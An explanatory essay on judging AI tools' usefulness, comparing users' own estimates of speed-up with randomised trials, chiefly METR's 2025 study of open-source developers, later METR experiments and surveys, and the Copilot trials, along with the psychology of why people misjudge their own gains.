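# Weighing first-person experience against controlled studies of AI capability and usefulness

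## What counts as experience, and what counts as a controlled study?

Evidence on whether an AI tool helps its users comes from their own accounts and from randomised controlled trials ("trials" for short). In a trial, chance decides which people or tasks get a treatment, such as a drug, a teaching method or a coding assistant, and the experimenters compare the outcomes. Users' accounts and trial results can contradict each other. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial in which programmers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, but their logged times were 19% longer with AI than without.

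The tools in that trial date from the first half of 2025 and are long out of date. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that ran it, began a second experiment in August 2025. In its report on that experiment, METR (2026) judged that developers had probably become faster with AI by then, but considered its data too unreliable to say by how much. Users' reports and experimental results still differ, though. After surveying 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR noted that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains from AI than field experiments do.

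### What a trial measures

Any claim that a tool helped compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the tool. If a programmer fixes a bug in forty minutes with an assistant, how much it helped depends on how long she would have taken without it under the same conditions. She cannot observe this, because she has already fixed the bug. Doctors have the same problem when a patient improves on a new treatment, since, as *The ethics of clinical trials* points out, the patient might have recovered anyway.

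An economist and a philosopher, Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, set out how a trial gets round this. Write Y₁ for the time a task takes with AI and Y₀ for the time it takes without. The effect on that task is Y₁ − Y₀, and one of the two numbers is always missing. But the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so a trial can estimate the average effect without observing the effect on any single task. (The trick works only for averages. A trial cannot, without further assumptions, give the median effect, or the share of people who gained.) What the experimenters actually see is this:

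average time with AI − average time without AI = average effect of AI + (other causes among the AI tasks − other causes among the rest)

The "other causes" are everything else that affects how long a task takes, such as its difficulty or how tired the programmer was. When people choose when to use AI, the bracket is rarely zero. A developer who gives the assistant her routine work and keeps the hard bugs for herself will see the AI tasks finish sooner even if the assistant contributes nothing. When a coin toss decides which tasks use AI, the choice is unrelated to difficulty or fatigue, so the bracket averages out to zero over many imagined repeats of the trial, even for causes that nobody has thought of.

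Even with randomisation, chance can leave the groups in a single trial unequal. Deaton and Cartwright quote a 1926 warning from Ronald Fisher, the statistician who argued for randomisation in farm experiments, that most experimenters would be shocked at how unevenly their plots fell. The 2025 trial had a mild case of this. Before tasks were randomly assigned, the developers forecast how long each would take without AI. The forecasts averaged 116 minutes for tasks later assigned to the AI group and 106 minutes for the others, a gap that chance easily explains. The raw times differed by 34%, and Becker and colleagues arrived at 19% after using the forecasts to adjust for difficulty. The 19% figure therefore depends on the developers' judgement of how hard their tasks were, although the study is known for showing that the same developers misjudge AI. Their judgement of difficulty was decent,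 with a correlation of 0.59 between forecast and actual times for the tasks done without AI.

Randomisation lets experimenters calculate how large the error from bad luck is likely to be, even in a small trial. They usually report it as a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repeated trials. For the 2025 result, the interval ran from +2% to +39%, where plus means slower with AI. In the second experiment, METR estimated −18% for the ten developers who came back, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for 47 new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both later intervals include zero. Someone who times ten emails with a chatbot and ten without might find the chatbot batch 15% quicker, but with an interval from 45% quicker to 30% slower, they would have learned very little about whether the chatbot saves time.

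The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for careless time logs or tasks that never entered the study. It can also mislead when a few very large effects dominate the average. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a treatment that helped a few people greatly but had an average effect of zero in the wider population. Standard tests wrongly rejected "no average effect" 14% of the time with 25 people in each group, and 6% of the time with 500. The effects of AI help may well be skewed in the same way. One developer told METR of tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand, and the result of a small trial depends heavily on which group a few such tasks are assigned to.

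Blinding means keeping people from knowing who got the treatment, as when both groups in a drug trial swallow pills that look identical. A programmer using a chatbot knows she is using it, and that may change how she works. She might, out of curiosity, try it on tasks she would normally do by hand. Several participants in the 2025 trial said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to overuse AI. Their expectations would have biased the results in the opposite direction, since they had forecast that AI would save them time. Deaton and Cartwright advise treating the lack of blinding as a reason to look for bias case by case, without assuming in advance that it is present or absent.

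A selection effect is a distortion that arises because those who enter or stay in a study differ from those who do not. An online forum for users of a coding assistant, for example, contains few of the people who tried it for a week and cancelled. Randomized trials can have selection effects too, because they can randomize only the people who join and the tasks they submit. In the second experiment, 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The experiment therefore likely missed tasks where AI helps most, which would lower the estimated speed-up. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

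Researchers divide such worries into internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether a study measured the true effect for its own participants and conditions. External validity is whether that effect holds for other people, tasks, tools or times. A programmer who carefully times her own work on a ten-year-old codebase may have a sound result for herself and still know little about the effect on a colleague starting a new app. The 2025 trial had sixteen developers, with an average of five years' experience on projects that averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues consider its results compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects.

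*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that the true effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeats of the METR trial with the same tools could plausibly show anything from 55% less time to 193% more. Most of that range must come from the borrowed assumption, since a single trial cannot show how much trials differ. Deaton and Cartwright resist the label "external validity" because it suggests that a good trial's average should hold elsewhere. They argue that using a result in a new place requires knowledge of how the treatment works, most of which comes from other kinds of research.

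Even with these limits, trials are hard to replace. Medicine's evidence hierarchies, which rank types of study by how much to trust them, usually put trials near the top. But a reader who dislikes a result can nearly always find a limit to complain about. This leaves room for motivated reasoning, in which wanting a particular conclusion affects how someone seeks or judges evidence.

### What a personal report contains

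A personal report is what someone says about their own use of a tool. Suppose a developer says that her assistant looped on the same error for ten minutes, that this is why she lost time this morning, that she is still twice as fast with it overall, and that developers in general are twice as fast. Each of these four claims needs a different kind of support.

The ten-minute loop is an observed event. To know it she had to be watching and to remember correctly, and a screen recording could check her. People can be good at this. The 2025 trial took its outcome from the minutes that developers logged for themselves, and on the tasks with usable recordings, the logged minutes gave a slowdown of 24% and the length of the recordings gave 25%. The measurement that contradicted the developers' beliefs was thus made of their own reports, of the humblest sort. (Logging has become harder since. Some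 developers in the second experiment had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.)

Saying that the loop made her lose the time is a causal claim. It would be false if she was answering email during those ten minutes, or if the error would have held her up for twenty minutes by hand. To know whether it's true, she needs to know what would have happened in that one episode without the AI, and sometimes she has a good idea. A participant in the 2025 trial said that he "wasted at least an hour" on a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and solved it alone. Spending the hour is an event, but calling it "wasted" is a causal claim. The claim is believable because he kept none of the code, though he may still have learned something about the problem. Enough of these stories together form a mechanistic account, an explanation of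 the steps by which a tool helps or harms. Even if every step is right, the net effect can still be unknown, because the account may list the hours lost and miss the minutes saved on forty other occasions.

"Twice as fast" is an estimate of effect size, equivalent to a −50% change in completion time. Making that estimate requires knowing how long all the work would have taken without AI, including the tasks that went by without incident. It also requires deciding whether to count speed or value. In METR's 2026 survey, the median reported change in speed was 3x, while three differently worded questions about the change in the value of respondents' work had medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, since people with AI take on extra tasks that have become quick to do but were never worth much, such as making a polished dashboard for data that a plain table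 would have served. But answers also differed noticeably between two of the value questions that METR had meant to be roughly equivalent. People who report an uplift, the factor by which AI raises their speed or the value of their work, may be honestly answering a slightly different question from the one they were asked.

Her own experience, however long, is a sample of one, so it is not enough to support a claim about developers in general. She would need to know about other developers, chosen in a way that does not favour enthusiasts, or have a good reason to think that their work resembles hers. Asking more people does not fix this by itself. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and nobody knows what the rest would have answered.

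How somebody gathered the evidence matters more here than where it comes from. If the developer tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, followed the result even when she didn't want to, and kept a log, she would be running a small trial on herself. Her statement about the size of the effect would then deserve much more weight, but the trial wouldn't add support for her statement about other developers.

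### Capability and usefulness

Some of the apparent conflict between users and trials comes from confusing capability, which is what a system can do, with usefulness, which is what changes when people have it. In the 2025 trial, the two differed within the same set of projects. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the participants used, could often write the core of the required change with no human help. But the agents typically left out documentation and important tests, and broke the projects' style rules. On a project with strict reviewers, somebody has to fix these problems, and it takes time to check and repair code they didn't write.

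A single observed event can settle a question of capability. If a user watched a model find a bug that she had failed to find for a week, then the model can find such bugs, at least sometimes, and no trial average can disprove that. Measuring how often it succeeds requires a count over many attempts. The Remote Labor Index provides such a count by giving AI agents real freelance projects and recording the share they complete to a standard that a paying client would accept. At its release the best agent completed 2.5%, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for the model Fable 5. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the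 two that lead its own capability index.

Low scores like these do not show that a tool is useless, since a draft that no client would accept may still save its human editor a day. Measuring usefulness requires including people in the experiment and deciding what to compare the tool with. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the older model's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of human work, a speed-up of 1.8x. No participant faced the prospect of working without AI, which had driven people out of the earlier experiment. But the 1.8x is relative to another AI model, so it cannot be compared with a user's claim to be twice as fast as she would be with no AI.

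Usefulness also depends on whose output one counts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed software work at 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Code review held up much of the gain, as colleagues took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of the code back. An engineer at one of these firms may be right that she writes far more code than before, even though her firm ships little more. Firms were not randomly assigned to adopt the agents, so the comparison depends on the assumption that early adopters would otherwise have developed much as later ones did.

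## What did the 2025 trial of AI coding tools find?

Between February and June 2025, sixteen programmers worked through their own to-do lists while a simulated coin toss decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use it. Becker and colleagues designed the trial to avoid two problems they saw in earlier research. Some studies timed people on artificial exercises. Others counted lines of code or similar output, which can grow without anyone getting more done.

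### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited developers who knew their projects very well. All of them helped maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and they had made an average of 1,500 changes to their projects. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the standard compiler for the language Haskell. Of the 51 developers who filled in a form, about 20 had enough history with their project and enough time to take part. A few dropped out early, and the researchers excluded one for cheating widely in a first batch of tasks. The researchers paid participants $150 an hour.

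Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split anything big into pieces of about two hours or less. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on a task only after these steps, so the decision could not influence the forecasts or how the task was defined. The developers finished 136 tasks on which AI was allowed and 110 on which it was not.

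On the AI-allowed tasks, the developers could use any AI tool they liked. They most often chose Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. On the no-AI tasks, they had to turn off even AI autocomplete but could still use search engines.

The developers logged the minutes they actively worked before submitting a change for a colleague to review, and separately the minutes they then spent on the reviewer's requests. Someone who worked on a bug for two and a half hours over a week, and then waited three days for a review, would log two and a half hours plus the time spent on fixes. The logged time included all work until the change was good enough to merge into the project, so developers could not appear faster by submitting sloppy AI code. For 27 tasks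 no review had happened by the end of the study, and the researchers filled in the average review-fix time (15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks, 9 for the others). As a check, they also tried a full hour for one group and nothing for the other, which moved the estimated slowdown only to 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

To estimate the effect, they fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

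log(time taken) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

"AI allowed" is 1 for tasks where AI was permitted and 0 for the rest. The logarithms turn the effect into a percentage, so a 30-minute task that takes 36 minutes counts the same as a 100-minute task that takes 120. The forecast term adjusts for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The change in completion time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

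*Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) describes the result as a comparison of actual times with the forecasts for working without AI. The ratio of actual to forecast time was 19% higher when developers could use AI. This figure is lower than the raw 34% mostly because the AI-allowed tasks had longer forecasts. Dividing out that difference lowers 34% to about 22%.

### Forecasts and result

Before the results were in, the researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the effect. These experts knew the study's design, the projects and how much experience the developers had with AI. The researchers offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction. All the groups expected AI to save time.

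| Who or what | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

The slowdown appeared across nearly the whole range of short, medium and long tasks, rather than coming from a few disastrous ones. Becker and colleagues estimate that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The estimates for the other quarter suggest a speed-up, but each is based on a handful of tasks.

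Newer tools have long since replaced the ones in the trial. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. According to Newman, none of the developers had yet adopted Claude Code or Codex, the agents that many programmers took up later that year. METR's later experiments point towards a speed-up, so the 19% slowdown is not a good estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed now.

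### Permission to use AI is not the same as skilled use

Developers were told they could use AI as much or as little as seemed helpful on the AI-allowed tasks, so the trial measured the effect of allowing AI. The researchers labelled screen recordings by hand to see how developers used it. In 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed tasks, developers prompted no AI model in 16.4%. In 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, they used AI anyway in three, at least once apparently by accident.

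Both departures shrink the measured difference between the groups. Developers used AI on about 84% of tasks where it was allowed and about 6% where it was not, a gap of 78 percentage points instead of the 100 that perfect compliance would give. If permission changed the times only by leading people to use AI, the slowdown from actual use would be nearer 25% (0.174 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.22, and e^0.22 − 1 ≈ 0.25). This estimate is rough because the labellers worked through shorter recordings first, so the recordings may not be typical, and because the 16.4% leaves out autocomplete. Reluctance to use AI is still a poor explanation for the result because, as Newman points out, underuse could hide a speedup but could not cause a slowdown.

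The slowdown is also odd because the developers could choose when to use AI. A developer who always knew when it would save her time would use it only then, so having the option could hardly slow her down. So the developers must often have used AI on tasks where it made them slower. They may have misjudged when it would help, or cared about something besides speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

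Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. Their training was part of a half-hour call in which they had to show that they could prompt the agent, accept its changes and undo them. The programmer Simon Willison thought the trial mainly showed that the tools have a steep learning curve, and that the developers were slower because they were still learning. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, replied that several earlier studies had found speed-ups among people who had no more experience with their tools than these developers had. Inexperience alone therefore doesn't explain why this trial got a different result.

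The trial has little data on whether developers get faster with practice. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks makes little difference, which is evidence against a learning curve that flattens within days, but not against one that takes hundreds of hours. The paper originally reported only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI, and readers gave this result a lot of weight. After publication, a second developer corrected their self-reported experience to over 100 hours. This developer was slower with AI, and the estimated effect for the two combined is about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long experience with Cursor makes people faster.

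Comparing work with and without AI would be difficult even in a trial of highly practised users. Rush pointed out that people who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. A trial would then show a growing benefit from AI even if AI-assisted work had not become faster.

The trial estimates the effect of letting experienced maintainers use AI as they saw fit, which is close to the choice a manager faces. It does not estimate how much an expert user could get out of the same tools. A month after publication, METR (2025) was careful to write that developers were slower "when allowed to use AI tools", and worried that people would conclude that AI tools were not generally capable or useful.

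### The statistical objections

The best-known complaint about the trial is that it included only sixteen developers. That is a fair complaint, but the trial randomly assigned tasks, rather than developers, to be done with AI allowed or without AI. Each developer's AI-allowed tasks were compared with the same developer's no-AI tasks, so it doesn't matter much that some people work faster than others. If eight developers had used AI and the other eight had not, a single very slow developer could have swung the result.

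The 246 tasks are not 246 independent pieces of evidence, because the same sixteen developers did all of them. One developer contributed 28 tasks and another only two. If the first happens to use AI badly, that affects all 28 results. Becker and colleagues allowed for this by "clustering", which treats one developer's tasks as related, and got similar intervals. They also ran a simulation that repeatedly drew developers at random from the sixteen, and then tasks from each developer, to see how much the result varied. This gave a somewhat wider interval, which matters because the original interval starts at +2% and would not have to widen much to include zero.

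The researchers' main confidence interval treats the sixteen developers as fixed, so it describes only how AI affected these people's tasks. That choice is defensible because the researchers didn't draw the developers at random from a larger population. The wider interval is more suitable for conclusions about maintainers of big projects in general, but it doesn't account for who volunteered. Heavy AI users may have avoided a study that would stop them from using AI on half their tasks. One participant said afterwards that this would probably deter them from joining another study.

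A more technical objection is that there may have been spillover between tasks. The usual analysis assumes that the time a task takes depends on whether AI was allowed for that task, and not on what happened with the others, which is part of what statisticians call the "stable unit treatment value assumption". This is often plausible in a drug trial, since one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's blood pressure. But here the same person did all the tasks in a batch, sometimes several at once, and chose their order after learning which ones allowed AI. If developers did the no-AI tasks first, while they were fresh, and left the AI-allowed ones for the end of the day, the AI-allowed tasks could take longer even if AI helped.

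Becker and colleagues had no reports of anyone doing this, but they could not see the developers' whole working days and accept that they cannot rule it out. Still, the effect of tiredness would have to be large to account for the whole result. The average developer did about fifteen tasks in a study planned to last a month or two, so most of the tasks did not fall on the same morning. Spillover is a better reason to distrust the exact width of the interval than to believe the true effect was a large speed-up.

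The equation can be criticised because it assumes that AI has the same percentage effect on everyone and that the errors are unrelated, which isn't quite true if fatigue or practice carries over from task to task. Random assignment gives some protection, and the estimate can still be a sensible average when AI helps some people and slows others. Becker and colleagues also tried four other ways of calculating the effect, including one that allows for fixed differences between developers, and all four showed a slowdown. Simply comparing the average times in the two groups, without a model, gives a larger slowdown of 34%. METR has since released the full dataset, so anyone can try a different method.

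Unfinished tasks deserve more attention than they usually get. Newman dismisses them because developers failed to complete only 13, seven without AI and six with it. The slowdown was 21% among developers who had none of these unfinished tasks, which supports him. But developers also deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. If developers dropped hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks would be easier, making the slowdown look larger than it was. The developers said that whether they could use AI didn't affect their decisions to drop tasks, and the researchers agreed after reviewing the dropped tasks.

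The uneven split of finished tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, might raise doubts about the result, although a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In METR's second experiment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Adjusting for the forecasts should remove part of any such bias, but not the part due to tasks that looked easy and turned out to be hard.

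Because the trial could not be blind, the developers might have worked extra hard on the no-AI tasks to outdo the AI. Researchers call this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Newman argues that such enthusiasm should fade as the novelty wears off, whereas the slowdown did not shrink over the study. That is decent evidence against a burst of early effort, but a steady desire to show what they could do unaided would not fade. Some participants reported overusing AI, but this does not explain the whole result either. Newman notes that developers who described their use as normal, and who accounted for 70 of the tasks, were also slowed down, though less than those who were experimenting or using as much AI as possible.

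Developers were paid by the hour, which gave them no financial reason to hurry. The rate was the same whether or not AI was allowed, so it would distort the comparison only if it led them to dawdle more with AI. That could have happened, because using AI involves waiting, and one developer spent the waits on Twitter. In the labelled recordings, waiting for AI took up about 4% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and idle time was also higher than on the other tasks. Slack may therefore explain part of the slowdown. The researchers had considered paying a bonus for finished tasks, but feared that developers would split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

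Developers may have taken longer with AI because they did more work. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take. If those lines were extra tests or features, the tasks done with AI were bigger. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), partly because automatically generated files make line counts vary widely, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. Developers who said AI had made their tasks grow were also slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

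None of these objections shows that AI sped the developers up, but together they make the interval's lower end of +2% look less secure. The trial is good evidence that these developers were not saving anything close to the 20% to 39% of their time that they and the experts estimated, and weaker evidence that AI slowed them down at all.

### Earlier trials with positive results

The most quoted earlier figure comes from a very different kind of experiment. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly chose which of them could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a change of −56% with an interval from −21% to −89% (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Several of the researchers worked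 for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

A strength of the trial is that everyone did the same task and had to pass the same twelve automatic tests to finish. But the task also suited Copilot. Erich Grunewald, commenting under Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022), a forum post that shared the result, expected it to be an upper bound on Copilot's benefits. The web has many examples of such servers for a model to learn from, and most programmers spend their time changing existing code rather than starting from nothing. Unlike most programmers, participants were also paid more for finishing sooner, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without.

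*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that every later study that extended this work to a broader population found a smaller gain. The largest of these studies was *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), published in *Management Science*. It combined three trials with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies had given some developers, chosen at random, earlier access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (packets of changes submitted for review) a week. At fixed working hours, that is equivalent to each pull request taking 21% less time.

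This 26% is the effect of using Copilot rather than having access to it. Many developers who were offered Copilot ignored it. At Microsoft only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and in all three companies 30% to 40% never tried it. Simply comparing people with and without access would mostly have compared non-users with non-users, so Cui and colleagues divided the difference in output by the effect of the offer on use. As in the calculation above, if access raised output by 10% and use by 40 percentage points, the effect of use would be 25%. The estimate applies to developers who use Copilot because they are offered it, and they may gain more or less than others would. The effect of access alone, the counterpart to METR's 19%, was considerably smaller.

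The interval for the combined gain is wide, from about 6% to 46%, even with thousands of developers, because output varied so much from week to week. The estimates for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. A fourth trial, which Accenture abandoned after a large layoff, pointed to a 39% fall, but that estimate is too noisy to mean much by itself. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

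The number of pull requests is a less reliable measure than time spent on tasks developers had defined beforehand, because a developer with an assistant might split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues also checked whether quality fell. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but code at Accenture compiled successfully less often.

The trials differed as much in their participants as in their measures. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. Becker and colleagues found some evidence of the same pattern within their own trial, with a greater slowdown on tasks that developers already knew how to do. An assistant is less useful to someone with five years on a project than to someone who would otherwise have to look everything up. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference between −56% and +19%, but these trials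 can't show how much, because the tools, pay and work also differed.

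## Can people tell how much a tool speeds them up?

The developers in the 2025 trial logged their own time and still believed afterward that AI had made them faster. A programmer never sees the same task done without AI, so she has to judge the speed-up from other things, such as how hard the work felt, which episodes she remembers, or what she already believed about AI.

### Why felt time misleads

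Experiments on very small tasks suggest that the error comes mostly from underestimating how long work takes with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group of people to predict how long they would need for jobs such as adding numbers or summarising a short text, with and without a chatbot. They then randomly assigned a second group to do the tasks with or without it while a hidden timer ran. The predicted time for unaided work was 99 seconds, close to the measured 93.7. With the chatbot, the predicted time was 43.3 seconds, but the measured time was 86.2. People therefore expected AI to save 55.7 seconds a task, while the measured saving was 7.5.

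Most of the unexpected time went on dealing with the chatbot. Participants spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 seconds reading and using the answer. Prompting took that long even though they pasted 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with the chatbot were 10 seconds slower than people without it. General optimism about getting help doesn't explain the error, because people predicted a saving of only about 11 seconds when Yu and colleagues asked about help from a highly intelligent person.

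All these tasks took less than five minutes, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now very old. A programmer who hands a two-hour job to an agent spends a much smaller share of the time typing prompts. The experiment is good evidence that people forget to count the work of using AI, but it can't show how large that mistake is in programming.

Effort may also mislead people about how long a task takes. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment by the same group with 1,237 people, found that AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while average completion times did not differ. If people judge time partly by how hard they worked, easier work will seem to take less time. The researchers suggest this as a possible source of the error but did not test it directly, and AI does not always reduce effort. In another of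 their studies, where people chose whether to use the chatbot, those who used it reported slightly more effort. In the 2025 trial, one developer told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference.

Waiting is harder to assess, because people may overestimate it if they watch a progress bar, or not count it at all if they read the news in the meantime. Developers in the 2025 trial spent so little time waiting that ignoring all of it would have thrown off their estimates by only about four percentage points. The error could be much bigger with agents that run for longer.

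Memory may also distort people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. A developer in the trial who had never used Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's work, judged that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. People remember saving that much time. Suppose AI saves someone three hours on one task in twenty but slows her down by twelve minutes on each of the other nineteen. She has lost 48 minutes overall, but she'll probably tell her colleagues about the three hours. This is only a plausible part of the explanation, because nobody measured what the developers in the trial remembered.

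### Beliefs about what causes what

People may also estimate the effect of AI from what they already believe about it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists changed people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to a fake heartbeat that they believed was their own. It sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but never at a picture of a snake. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but thought them meaningless. They had apparently concluded that they were less afraid of snakes, yet their answers showed no sign of this when the experimenters asked them directly how frightened they were.

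Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. Their explanations therefore tend to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

People can misremember an earlier state in a similar way. In another experiment from the review, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A programmer who compares her speed today with her memory of working before AI may be relying on a similarly revised memory, though the experiment tested memory of opinions rather than working speed.

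Nisbett and Wilson wrote about judgements and choices, so applying their argument to hours of work is a stretch. Its standing in psychology is also uncertain. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

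Still, the idea fits the 2025 data rather well. An AI assistant is a noticeable and plausible reason for finishing sooner, because it produces code in seconds that would take minutes to type. If the developers' estimates came mostly from that belief, weeks of use should hardly have changed them, and they barely moved. The estimates probably didn't come from that belief alone, though, because the outside experts, who had only a description of the study, expected an even larger saving and so were more wrong than the developers.

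### When experience earns trust

Long experience does sometimes produce excellent intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who could pick a good plan without comparing it with others, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on whether the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and whether the expert has had a real chance to learn those regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

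Confidence does not make a judgment reliable when these conditions are missing. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

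The two conditions hold for some kinds of judgement that a developer makes when she uses AI. She can often find out within a minute whether generated code works by running the tests, though she learns much less from a bug that surfaces a year later. She also finds out how long a task takes every time she finishes one. Even when AI was allowed, the developers in the 2025 trial could predict which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times.

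Knowing which jobs to give the AI is harder, because the tool keeps changing. A lesson she learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the spring of 2025 could have been wrong by that autumn. She gets no feedback at all on how much time AI saves her, so her estimate could be off by half for ten years and nothing would correct it. Someone can therefore be very good at working with AI and still have little idea of how much it speeds her up.

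She could get the missing feedback by running a small trial on herself, but she would need many tasks. The developers in the 2025 trial in effect did this, with about fifteen tasks each. Some tasks took minutes and others hours, so a 19% difference would have been nearly impossible to notice.

Practice without such feedback may even make people's estimates worse. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with a chatbot and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster without it, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. This was a single short session, and Yu and colleagues accept that people may have stuck with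 AI out of inertia. In their other experiment, though, frequent AI users were no better at predicting how much time it would save.

### The gap of 40 percentage points

The 2025 trial is the key measurement of how far people misjudge a speed-up, because the researchers measured the tool's effect on developers' speed and asked the same developers to estimate it. When METR published its 2026 survey, it knew of no other study of AI and productivity that had done this. The gap between the developers' estimate of −20% and the measured +19% is 39 percentage points, which people usually round to 40.

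METR thought the evidence for this gap was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and considered making it the headline. The gap is large across the whole confidence interval for the slowdown. If the true slowdown was only 2%, the lower end, the developers were still wrong by 22 points, and if it was 39%, the upper end, they were wrong by 59. METR also expected the gap to carry over to other settings better than the slowdown would, which is reasonable but was a guess.

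The trial doesn't justify taking 39 points off whatever speedup people claim, because sixteen maintainers of mature projects in early 2025 are far too few and too unusual to support a general correction. The arithmetic is also ambiguous. A developer who says she is three times as fast is claiming that her tasks take 67% less time. Taking 39 points off that leaves 28%, which makes her 1.4 times as fast. But the trial's developers also took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (1.19 ÷ 0.80), and if that ratio carries over instead, she is twice as fast. The trial gives no reason to prefer one correction to the other, or to think that the error has stayed the same size as the tools improved.

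The reports may still contain information despite the gap, because the gap is only a difference between two averages. The developers who felt they had gained the most might have gained more than the rest, even if every developer guessed too high.

### What people reported in 2026

People now report much larger gains. In METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, the median reported gains were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. Only 87 of the 349 respondents were software engineers. The largest group was academics and PhD students, with 129.

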